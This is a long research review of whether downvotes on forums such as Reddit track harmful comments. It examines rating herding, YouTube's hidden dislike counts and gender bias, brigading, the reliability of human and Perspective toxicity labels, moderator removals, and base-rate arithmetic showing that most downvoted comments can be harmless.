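Such errors may remain even after many people have voted. In *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025) show this with a mathematical model. Each person's rating in the model combines their private opinion with the average they see, and some people give the average more weight than others. Suppose half the raters privately think a film deserves one star and ignore the average, while the other half think it deserves five but move halfway towards the average before rating. The mean of their private opinions is 3, but the displayed average settles at about 2.3, with the first half giving 1 and the second half about 3.7. More raters won't fix this, because the half who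 ignore the average always have more influence on it. The model is about average ratings, not net votes, but downvoters who ignore the current score could distort it in a similar way.

Late votes may also carry less information than early ones. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), which is about governance votes in online communities, argues that once people can see which side is winning, they have less reason to examine the case themselves, because one more vote won't change the result. They may sensibly defer to earlier voters, but the margin then overstates how many people reached the same judgement independently. If the same is true of downvotes, a score of −40 isn't ten times as much evidence against a comment as −4.

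Timing affects a comment's score even without herding. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes earlier findings that reviews posted early get more "helpful" votes because more people see them, and that those votes help keep them on top. A dangerous comment posted late in a long thread may avoid downvotes because few people scroll that far.

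### Dislikes of women's videos on YouTube

On 10 November 2021, YouTube stopped showing the public how many dislikes a video had. Viewers could still dislike videos, and researchers could still download the counts until 13 December. In *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, Freimane (2024) used these 34 days to study how people's behaviour changed when they could no longer see the counts.

She looked at trending videos in the United States and Canada, from channels whose profile photo showed one clear face, and used software to guess the person's gender. Before the change, women's videos averaged 4,067 dislikes, 43% more than the 2,836 for men's videos. Views and likes did not differ significantly.

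Women and men also made different videos, with women's channels more often about lifestyle, for example, and men's about gaming and sport. To allow for this, Freimane trained a model on men's videos from before the change. It predicted a video's dislikes from its views, likes, comments, category, country and timing, and from whether the channel was verified or earned advertising money. She used Lasso, a method that penalises large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. The model explained 96% of the variation in dislikes on men's videos held back for testing. She then used it to estimate how many dislikes each woman's video would have got if a man had made it, and included that estimate in her comparison.

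With this adjustment and controls for views, age and topic, women received 14% more dislikes than men for comparable videos. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.041) but much smaller than 43%. The model made little difference, since the estimate without it was 13%. Most of the drop probably comes from the simpler controls and from using logarithms, which give less weight to videos with very many dislikes.

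After YouTube hid the counts, dislikes of women's videos fell by 21% relative to men's, or 24% with the model's predictions included. (Freimane reads these percentages directly from logarithmic estimates. Converted exactly, they are about 19% and 21%.) The relative fall was largest among the most disliked videos, reaching 35% at the 90th percentile, compared with 12 to 16% near the bottom of the distribution.

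This fits YouTube's reason for the change. The company wanted to stop "dislike attacks", in which many people drive up a video's dislikes regardless of its quality, and it had found in a test that hiding the count reduced them. When the count is hidden, attackers can't see it rise or tell whether others have joined in. Such an attack is a form of harassment, so a very high dislike count may mean that the video's creator is being harmed rather than causing harm.

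Freimane also tested whether viewers moved their hostility to the comments. In 26 million comments, the tone stayed about the same or became slightly more positive. Even before the change, comments on women's videos were more positive than those on men's, averaging 0.33 against 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. Women were getting more dislikes but friendlier comments, which is another reason not to treat dislikes and comments as interchangeable.

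Korea and Japan served as a placebo test. Freimane found no gender gap in dislikes there, and hiding the counts had no detectable effect on women's dislikes relative to men's. In North America, women's uploads rose 8.4% relative to men's after YouTube hid the counts, and their views rose 15.5%. Neither rose in Korea and Japan. This makes it less likely that a general change on YouTube caused the North American increases, though the countries differ in many other ways.

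The study has several weak points:

- The model never saw what people said in their videos. "Comparable" means similar in topic, popularity and so on, so two such videos could express very different opinions.
- Some of the model's inputs may themselves reflect bias. If attackers also leave comments, a high comment count makes the model predict more dislikes, and part of the attack looks like a feature of the video.
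- The predictions fit the main data less well than the 96% suggests. In the comparisons of dislikes before and after the change, a 1% increase in predicted dislikes went with an increase of only 0.11 to 0.15% in actual ones.
- The data after the change covers only 34 days. Freimane concludes that the gender gap disappeared, and her best estimate is that women then got 4% fewer dislikes than men, but the margin of error is wide enough to include the original 14% gap.
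- All the videos were trending, so the results may not apply to small channels. The software also misclassified about 12% of women's channels in a hand-checked sample, which would tend to make the gap look smaller.

The before-and-after result is the strongest part, because it follows the same channels throughout and the trends for women and men were parallel until the change. It shows fairly convincingly that part of the difference in dislikes depended on the count being visible. It doesn't directly show that attacks were responsible, since Freimane inferred them from the pattern of dislikes and did not observe people organising them.

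### Brigades and smaller tricks

Brigading is organised voting by outsiders, for example when members of one subreddit follow a link to another and downvote what they find there. In the forum of 1,000 readers, 100 such visitors could lower the civil majority comment's score from +70 to −30, below the minority comment's, without any regular member changing their mind.

Glenski and Weninger describe how Reddit tried to prevent this with "no-participation" links, which let people read a subreddit but not vote there unless they subscribe to it. A Yankees fan who followed one to a forum for the Red Sox, a rival baseball team, couldn't downvote the posts there. They also describe smaller tricks, such as asking a few friends to upvote a new post so that it survives its first minutes, or downvoting competing posts to move one's own up the page. Someone who downvotes a competing post for this reason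 isn't judging its content, and may even think it is the better post.

Glenski and Weninger think spam filters can stop most brigades, while Datta and Adar call them hard to detect. The difficulty probably depends on the kind of brigade. One person voting from many accounts at the same internet address leaves an obvious trace, but a few hundred real people who click a link and vote look much like ordinary visitors.

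Datta and Adar inferred conflicts between subreddits from users whose comments did well in one and badly in another, and found that these conflicts often ran in both directions. But this method identifies users who received downvotes outside their home subreddit, and Reddit doesn't publish who cast them. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of how many downvotes come from brigades.

Freimane describes different defences that other sites have tried. Goodreads temporarily limits ratings and reviews of a book when it sees unusual activity, and the film site IMDb changes how it weights reviews. The games shop Steam leaves its scores alone but shows positive and negative reviews over time, so customers can see when a game has had a sudden burst of negative ones.

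## How harm is labelled, and how far the labels can be trusted

To find out whether votes track harm, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the votes. They mostly use labels from paid raters, scores from toxicity classifiers, or moderator removals. Reports from the people a comment targets would often be better evidence, but they are harder to collect. All of these measures can be wrong, and the most troublesome error is that some of them, like votes, partly reflect whether somebody agreed with the comment.

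### How raters produce a toxicity label

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) explain how they made each choice in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, beginning with the wording of the question. In a pilot, they asked 300 online workers what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", and chose "toxic" because people gave it the broadest meaning. About 60% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults, while only 16% mentioned threats or intimidation, so the word probably makes raters think of rudeness more than danger.

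The researchers used a five-point scale, from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". In another pilot, ten people rated each comment, and for 78% of comments, five ratings were enough to come close to the average of all ten. More raters would have cost more and added little, so they settled on five per comment. They labelled each comment with its median rating rather than its highest, because one unusually sensitive person could determine the highest. In the main study, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

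Many datasets simply label each item by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that did this. More than half of the datasets did not report who the annotators were, and only three gave their political leanings. The survey distinguishes guidelines that give raters a definition to apply from guidelines that ask for the raters' own judgement. A single label makes sense when all raters apply the same definition, but when they are asked for their own judgement, a majority vote discards the views of those in the minority.

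Small panels also add luck. Suppose 40% of people would call a comment toxic. The probability that at least three of five randomly chosen raters do so is

10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

Nearly a third of such comments would therefore be labelled "toxic" even though most people disagree. With about 100 raters, that share would be below 2%.

### How much raters differ

In the main study by Kumar and colleagues, all five raters chose the same point on the toxicity scale for only 15% of comments. About 53% of comments had a median rating of "Not at all toxic", and the raters were unanimous on 28% of those, or about 15% of the whole dataset. So almost all the unanimous ratings were "Not at all toxic". The low rate of unanimity overstates how much raters usually disagree, because the researchers deliberately included many disputed comments and because an exact match on a five-point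 scale is a strict test of agreement.

Some of the disagreement is related to the raters' identity and experience. LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of other raters of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic. If other raters did so for 30% of comments, LGBTQ+ raters would do so for about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed it as for those who hadn't, perhaps because witnesses get used to it. The researchers asked about these experiences after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced the answers. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did conservatives and liberals.

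These figures are for random comments, so opposite reactions to different kinds of content could cancel out. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked at three kinds separately. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English, and five with swear words that weren't aimed at any group. The raters also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs. The table gives the correlations between beliefs and ratings.

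| Raters who scored higher on | Anti-Black posts: offensive | African American English posts: racist | Posts with swear words: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | Not significant | +0.25 |

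Raters' beliefs mattered more to their ratings than their race did. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English. In a second study, set up much like an ordinary labelling project, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

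The strongest correlation in the table is partly to be expected, because the questionnaire on racist beliefs and the posts cover some of the same opinions. The questionnaire measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five anti-Black posts argued that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". People who hold that opinion are unlikely to find the post offensive, so the rating partly measures whether they agree with it. Liang and Zhang's Hong Kong experiments found a similar pattern with comments about political camps. If researchers check downvotes against labels like these, the two may match only because voters and raters dislike the same opinions.

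Using many more raters reduces the effect of chance but doesn't solve this problem. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. All 123 raters were from the United States, and each judged every conversation. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation. (A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each, from the United States and India.) Each rater answered 16 questions about dangers, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

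A safety expert at the company also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. With 104 raters, chance can't explain much of this imbalance. The experts may have noticed dangers that other people missed. They may also have applied company policy more strictly, and that policy covers things like promoting brands and celebrities, which hardly count as harm.

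### Newer work on who disagrees

Two 2026 papers appear to reach different conclusions about how much raters' demographics explain differences in their ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined comments with polarised ratings from several datasets, including Kumar's and the larger DICES set, and found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of the polarisation.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets, again including Kumar's, with a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter overall and some comments being worse overall. After this adjustment, no rater characteristic predicted ratings by itself in a hate-speech dataset or an offensiveness dataset. In the hate-speech data, however, age and politics together did predict ratings. Older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives, but higher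 ratings among strong liberals. In Kumar's data, the best predictors were whether the rater minded seeing the particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. That is not much of an explanation, since answering these questions is close to rating the comment's toxicity again.

The results are compatible if groups react differently to particular comments without any group being stricter overall. Maurer and colleagues could also have missed small effects, because they used a strict criterion and only about 16% of Kumar's data. Their most practical result comes from a dataset with 4,309 raters in several countries. They split the raters at random into two halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. So even panels with the same mix of ages, genders and countries can produce different labels.

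Whether conservatives see more or less harm than others also depends on the posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, conservatives tended to label posts "hate speech" more often than others did, whereas in Sap's studies they found anti-Black posts less offensive. The most likely reason is that the posts attacked different people, though the 2026 study's agreement figures aren't enough to confirm this.

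Those figures are a good example of how misleading raw agreement can be. Pairs of raters agreed on the hate-speech label 91% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.32. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. A kappa of 0.32 with 91% agreement implies chance agreement of roughly 87%. Chance agreement was this high because most posts plainly contained no hate speech, and the raters agreed mostly on those posts.

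### Does harm depend on who is asked?

Kumar and colleagues call toxic content "an inherently subjective problem", and many other researchers agree. One could go further and argue that harm has no meaning independent of raters. If so, comparing votes with harm labels would only show whether one group's reactions resemble another's.

A common reply is that people disagree about borderline remarks but agree about threats and slurs. The closest figures come from another pilot by Kumar and colleagues, in which 200 people rated 800 comments that the researchers had sorted by Perspective score. Agreement was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1, 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% for those above 0.9.

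This gives the reply limited support. Raters agreed more about clearly harmless comments than about those with the highest scores. Perspective also gives high scores to harmless swearing, so the top group isn't limited to threats and slurs. Kumar and colleagues don't give separate agreement figures for threats or slurs, but they did ask raters to classify toxic comments as insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks or sexual harassment. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they chose exactly the same categories only 0.4% of the time. Exact matches are less likely because raters could choose several categories, but the typical kappa for these choices was also only 0.10.

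A better answer to the objection is that harm happens to the person affected, not to the rater. If the threat in the car forum leaves its target afraid to go home, the target is afraid whatever five raters think of the comment. Whether a dose of a supplement is dangerous is a medical question. The objection is strongest for remarks whose only effect is to offend, because any harm they do consists of somebody's reaction. Even then, the target's reaction seems more relevant than a stranger's.

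### Asking the people targeted

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) go part of the way towards asking the targets. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jewish people, women and LGBTQ+ people. For each post, half the raters belonged to the group the post was about and half did not, and all of them judged whether the post would be toxic to that group.

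Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. In posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, outsiders were especially likely to see harm that members didn't. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised. Outsiders' labels therefore don't consistently overstate or understate harm compared with members' labels.

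The 27.5% figure probably overstates how much group membership matters. Each side had only about three raters, and two panels of three from the same group would also disagree fairly often. But chance doesn't explain why outsiders called posts toxic more often. The posts were machine-written, and a language model had invented a conversation around many of them. Adding a conversation changed some labels from harmless to toxic and others from toxic to harmless, which suggests that ratings of isolated comments can be wrong in both directions.

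Even these raters were not reporting harm to themselves. A real target may know that the sender has their address, or that this is the tenth message today, which no rater or classifier could tell from the text. But reports miss people who leave a site without complaining. They also work badly for dangerous advice, since someone with liver damage may never connect it with a forum post. Reports can also be dishonest, or honest but biased, like the flags from people who reported abuse of their own side more often.

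### How Perspective turns labels into scores

Raters can't read every comment on Reddit, so large studies usually rely on a classifier, most often Jigsaw's Perspective, which grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia and launched in 2017. Jigsaw trained it to estimate toxicity from text alone, using human-labelled comments from Wikipedia and other communities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

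Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment does not match the instructions given to raters. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions accepted either condition alone. A rude remark that nobody would leave over could therefore count as toxic in the training data. It is also doubtful that toxic comments generally drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts made people spend less time on social media, so such posts evidently keep some readers there.

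Perspective's scores can be read as probabilities only where half of all comments are toxic. Suppose 90% of comments with a certain score are toxic when the data is evenly split, which makes the odds 9 to 1. In a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds would be 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47, so only about 32% of comments with that score would be toxic.

Kumar and colleagues' raters considered about half of the comments that Perspective scored above 0.9 toxic. The researchers also examined the 200 comments on which Perspective and the raters differed most. Of the 100 that Perspective scored too high, 82 contained swearing that didn't bother the raters. One was "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the 100 it scored too low, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, and 9 were threats of violence or rape. These were the worst errors, not typical ones, but they are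 serious for anyone studying harm. A classifier that scores swearing too high and threats too low can make a forum where people swear a lot look more dangerous than one where people threaten each other.

Other errors affect particular groups of speakers:

- In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it.
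- Later studies found that Perspective too often flagged African American English and slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed, while missing hatred expressed without slurs.
- An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure these errors but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the training data. Sap and colleagues tried to infer whose judgement the scores resemble. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated slightly better with ratings from people who had more racist beliefs (0.29) than from people who had fewer (0.17). Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

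Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users versions that stayed the same. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts for language models, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. This affects comparisons between studies, and sometimes within one. Blumer and Kleinberg used Reddit scores from 2023 and 2024 but Wikipedia scores from 2018 or earlier, so the retraining could distort any comparison of the two sites' toxicity levels, though not the trends within each site.

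According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. Nobody will be able to produce new Perspective scores after that, but Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective.

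The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Newer models such as Llama Guard let researchers define harm themselves, which helps separate threats from rudeness, but studies that use different definitions will measure different things.

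### What moderators remove

Votes alone don't remove anything on Reddit, as Guo and Caine (2025) point out in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*. So moderator removals are a useful check on votes, but many of the rules moderators enforce have little to do with harm.

ChangeMyView is a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019). The rules forbid rudeness and hostility, but also replies that don't challenge the original post, so moderators may remove a comment that only agrees politely. They don't remove comments for the opinions in them, so removals there probably depend less on disagreement than in many other communities.

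In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the rules that moderators actually follow. They trained a separate model for each subreddit on removed and surviving comments from 2016 and 2017, then identified the words and phrases that made removal more likely. Insults to people's intelligence scored high in almost every subreddit. In a fantasy football subreddit, "should I use" also scored high, apparently because members weren't supposed to start threads about their own teams. In r/Games, moderators often removed comments that criticised game companies. Kim and colleagues suspect that the moderators thought these comments added nothing to the discussion, but a removal for that reason is close to a downvote for disagreement.

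Moderators also seem sensitive to being discussed. In 34% of subreddits, they had removed more than 80% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". The researchers had built the dataset so that half the comments were removed ones, while on Reddit only about 5% are, so 80% in the dataset corresponds to about 17% on Reddit. That is still more than three times the usual rate, though some of these comments may have been abusive. The researchers also had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Of 60 subreddit models, 16 predicted that all 50 would be removed. This may partly be because the comments sounded unnatural.

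The same data is little help in judging whether moderators favour one side in politics. The word "Trump" had a removal score of 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history, but 0.58 in r/politics. It looks like moderators were enforcing rules against off-topic comments, and the scores don't distinguish comments that supported Trump from those that opposed him. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare equally civil comments from both sides in the same subreddit, ideally with information about the moderators' own views.

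Missing data is another problem, because most moderators keep their logs private. Guo and Caine used logs from 340 subreddits that had chosen to publish them, and these may not be typical. Archives of Reddit comments are also incomplete, because moderation bots remove some comments before the archive can copy them, and human removals can leave only the word "removed" where the text was.

Removals aren't completely independent of votes either. Moderators can often see a comment's score, and a very low score may draw their attention. Removal also affects the score, since readers can't vote on a comment they can no longer see. A threat that a bot deletes at once gets no downvotes, while a comment that breaks the rules on ChangeMyView often stays up for hours. Researchers comparing removals with scores can therefore use only comments that stayed up long enough for people to vote on them.

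## How often downvoted comments are harmful

Knowing what share of downvoted comments are harmful, and what share of harmful comments readers downvote, would answer most of this question. The largest studies report neither figure. One averages over users, another counts likes on a site without downvotes, and a third records votes on web pages instead of comments.

### Similar trends, possibly different comments

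In the largest of these studies, Blumer and Kleinberg analyzed 123 million Reddit comments. They found that toxicity and the share of downvoted comments (scores of 0 or lower) followed similar trends, both across users and over the years.

Per-user averages can't show whether the comments readers downvoted were the toxic ones. Suppose Ana and Ben have each written 100 comments. Ana insults people in 10 of hers, and readers downvote 10. Ben insults people in 2 of his, and readers downvote 2. The user with more insults also has more downvoted comments, but Ana's 10 downvoted comments may not be her 10 insults. In political threads, her allies might upvote her insults to the other side and downvote her comments defending a tax they hate. The averages would then be the same even though readers downvoted none of her toxic comments.

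People who joined the site before about 2013 tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, while those who joined later tended to become more toxic. The trend in downvoting also switched from falling to rising, but only among people who joined around 2015. For people who joined between those dates, toxicity tended to rise over time while readers downvoted a shrinking share of their comments. The dates held up when Blumer and Kleinberg resampled their data ten times, so the gap is probably not noise. If readers had mainly been reacting to toxicity, the two reversals should have come at about the same time.

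The paper is also inconsistent about how a stricter definition of "downvoted" affects the results. According to the methods section, the results for cut-offs from −1 to −10 are "qualitatively similar". According to the results section, the trends over users' lifetimes did not change over the years at any negative cut-off except the mildest. If the second account is right, the reversal depends largely on comments with scores close to zero, where a single downvote can determine whether a comment counts as downvoted.

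In their supplement, Blumer and Kleinberg plotted each comment's score against its toxicity and compared the toxicity of downvoted comments with that of the rest. They gave no correlation coefficient for either comparison, and in the main text they treat score and toxicity as separate sources of information.

### Likes for rude comments on Facebook

On Facebook, fairly rude comments get more likes than polite ones. In *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues collected about 6.5 million comments on 11,305 posts by 33 mainstream news outlets in October 2018 and scored their toxicity with Perspective. Likes increased with toxicity up to about the 80th percentile, a score of 0.53, and then declined. Comments near that score are fairly inflammatory but contain less swearing than the highest-scoring ones. The pattern appeared for liberal, conservative and neutral outlets,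 and was strongest for liberal ones.

The researchers had predicted that toxic comments would attract more likes, and they call this result partial support. That seems fair, since readers apparently like somewhat toxic comments but are less keen on the most toxic fifth. If people vote the same way on Reddit, a moderately abusive comment could easily score higher than a polite one.

Facebook has no downvote, so the like count doesn't show how many readers objected. In the Arizona newspaper study by Rains and colleagues, uncivil comments got more thumbs-up and more thumbs-down than civil ones, and toxic Facebook comments may likewise have drawn both more approval and more disapproval. Differences in readership may also explain part of the pattern. Articles whose most-liked comments were toxic tended to receive more comments, so they probably had more readers, which would increase the likes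 on all their comments.

The commenters were not typical of the public either. When the researchers asked a representative sample of 2,200 Americans to comment on some of the same articles, the average toxicity of their comments was 0.19, compared with 0.33 for the real ones. In surveys, people who often comment on politics also had stronger party loyalties and more polarised opinions than people who don't. If the people who vote on comments resemble the people who write them, scores reflect the judgement of an unusually combative group.

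### Downvoted pages and toxic comments on Dissenter

Dissenter was a browser tool from the social network Gab that let its users comment on any web page. Rye, Blackburn and Beverly (2020), in *Reading In-Between the Lines*, collected 1.68 million Dissenter comments on 588,000 web addresses. Users could vote on both pages and comments, but the researchers couldn't see the votes on comments, so they could only compare a page's score with the toxicity of the comments about it.

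Pages with negative scores generally had more toxic comments than pages with positive scores. Rye and colleagues suggest that users downvoted pages they disagreed with, and that the same disagreement provoked toxic comments. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a harmless page can attract both downvotes and toxic comments. For example, readers who disagree with a news article might give it 20 thumbs-down and then post abuse on its comment page.

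The same thing could happen inside a Reddit thread. Suppose a polite comment in favour of road charges has a score of −30, and it has five abusive replies, each with a score of +10. A researcher who compared whole threads would find that threads with heavily downvoted comments are more toxic, but comparing individual comments in this thread would show the opposite, because readers upvoted all the abuse.

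The most toxic comments on Dissenter were on pages with scores near zero. This is probably due more to small comment counts than to how people voted. About 415,000 of the 588,000 pages had no votes at all, and many pages had very few comments. A page whose only comment is vile has an extreme average toxicity, whereas a page with 50 comments will usually have a more moderate average.

### Where comment-level figures could come from

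The Civil Comments dataset, a large collection of comments from news sites, would allow a more direct comparison. It includes toxicity labels from human raters and the number of readers who pressed "disagree" on each comment. To keep the topic constant, researchers could compare comments on the same article and check whether those with many "disagree" reactions are toxic more often than those with few.

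The "disagree" button has a narrower meaning than Reddit's downvote arrow, so if readers rarely pressed it on abusive comments, they may just have been following the label. A strong link between "disagree" votes and toxicity would be more informative, because it would mean that readers use even this button to vote against rudeness.

Researchers could also look up the scores of comments that moderators later removed. That would show how many of the removed comments readers had already downvoted, at least among those that stayed up long enough to collect votes.

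### Why most downvoted comments can be harmless

As with flags, most downvotes may fall on harmless comments simply because there are so many more of them. Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments, of which 300 are harmful. Readers downvote 40% of the harmful comments and 6% of the others. (These rates are invented.)

| | Downvoted | Not downvoted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 180 | 300 |
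| Harmless | 582 | 9,118 | 9,700 |
| Total | 702 | 9,298 | 10,000 |

Of the 702 downvoted comments, 120 (about 17%) are harmful. That is almost six times the forum's overall rate of 3%, so a downvote is evidence of harm. But most downvoted comments are harmless, and 180 of the forum's 300 harmful comments were not downvoted.

Whether downvotes are a good enough measure of harm depends on how someone uses them. A moderator looking for harmful comments would find one in about every six downvoted comments, compared with one in 33 by reading at random. That makes the votes very useful to the moderator, as long as there is another way to find the other 180 harmful comments. If a researcher labels every downvoted comment "harmful", most of those labels will be wrong.

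More generally, if a share b of comments is harmful, and readers downvote a share h of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of downvoted comments that are harmful is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Small changes in the forum make a big difference to the result:

| Forum | Harmful comments (b) | Harmful ones downvoted (h) | Harmless ones downvoted (f) | Downvoted comments that are harmful |
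|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3% | 40% | 6% | 17% |
| More voting on opinion | 3% | 40% | 15% | 8% |
| Stricter moderators | 1% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| Much more abuse | 15% | 40% | 6% | 54% |

Readers treat harmful comments the same way in all four forums. In the second, they are quicker to downvote opinions they dislike, which more than halves the share of downvoted comments that are harmful. In the third, moderators delete most harmful comments before anybody votes, so fewer remain to be downvoted. The share measured in one subreddit therefore can't simply be applied to another, even if readers in both object equally strongly to abuse.

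In the original example, half of the downvoted comments would be harmful only if readers downvoted about 1.2% of harmless comments instead of 6%. A rate that low seems unlikely on a site where people downvote unfunny jokes, reposts and opinions they disagree with.

The example also shows why a correlation coefficient wouldn't be enough, and why the two shares are much easier to interpret. The correlation between being harmful and being downvoted is about 0.23 here. Dismissing the votes because that correlation is weak would miss something, and so would trusting them because it is highly significant. In a dataset as large as Blumer and Kleinberg's, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant.

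### Harm that readers can't see or don't mind

The 40% in the example is an average over different kinds of harm. Suppose 200 of the 300 harmful comments are abusive and the other 100 give dangerous advice in a friendly, confident tone. If readers downvote 114 of the abusive comments (57%) and 6 of the dangerous ones (6%), the total is still 120. But readers would then downvote dangerous advice as often as harmless comments, so their votes would not help distinguish the two.

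Readers can downvote advice for being false only if they recognise the error. On a home remedies forum, someone who recommends a liver-damaging dose may sound experienced, and the people who know better may have left. Readers who try the dose and feel fine for a week may come back to upvote the advice. If a pharmacist replies with a warning, the regulars may even downvote it as scaremongering. A forum of pharmacists would probably do much better, so the problem depends partly on who votes.

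Comparing vote scores with toxicity would miss the harm in a friendly, upvoted comment that gives harmful medical advice. A classifier would give the comment a low toxicity score, so researchers would count it as harmless and rightly upvoted. To test votes on medical advice, they would need doctors or pharmacists to judge the advice without seeing the vote scores.

In other cases, readers see the harm and approve of it. Suppose a member of a collectors' forum posts the home address of a dealer who supposedly sells fakes. Other members think the dealer deserves it and upvote the post to the top. The dealer either doesn't vote on the forum or has one vote against several hundred.

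In at least one case of this kind of harm on Dissenter, a user posted what looked like a federal official's home address and wished for an "accident" to happen to that person. The platform banned the account, one of only eight bans that Rye and colleagues found among about 47,000 active users. Votes on comments weren't visible, so it is unclear whether readers had downvoted the post.

### What happens when the downvote button goes away

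Some researchers have approached the question from another direction. If downvotes hold harm down, discussions should get worse when a community hides the button.

The votes could have this effect in two obvious ways. Commenters may behave better to avoid losing points, and low scores may push bad comments out of sight before other people imitate them. Kim, Guess and colleagues found experimental evidence of such imitation. They showed some survey participants the two most-liked Facebook comments on an article before asking them to write their own. When those comments were extremely toxic, the toxicity of participants' own comments was 0.33, compared with 0.21 among people who saw the same articles without comments. Civil comments had no significant effect.

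The test measures the effects of downvotes, so it gives only indirect evidence of whether they identify harm. Readers might downvote every threat, but if the people who write threats don't care, hiding the button would change little even though the votes had identified harm perfectly. A clear deterioration would therefore be good evidence that downvotes measure harm, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence that they don't.

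J. Nathan Matias developed CivilServant, software that lets moderators run randomised experiments in their own communities (Citizens and Technology Lab, *CivilServant*, 2025). Matias and colleagues tested the effect of hiding downvotes in r/politics in a field experiment. It found no substantial benefit, according to a Tildes discussion, *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*. *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) reports that a larger percentage of commenters were people who hadn't been vocal in political subreddits before.

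People in the Tildes discussion pointed out serious limits to the experiment. It hid the downvote button only by changing the page's styling, so the button stayed visible to the approximately 55% of users on mobile devices and to others who had switched off the subreddit's styling. One participant estimated that the change reached less than 40% of voters. If removing the button for everyone would change some outcome by 10%, reaching 40% of voters might change it by only about 4%, which is much harder to detect. According to the same participant, the researchers said that they had too little data for firm conclusions. The finding of "no substantial benefit" also doesn't rule out that hiding the button did damage.

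Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues had far more data but no random assignment. They collected 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits between 2010 and early 2018, a period in which nine of the subreddits changed their voting buttons. Two coders labelled 4,500 comments for features such as emotional language, unsupported arguments and references to facts, and a language model labelled the rest.

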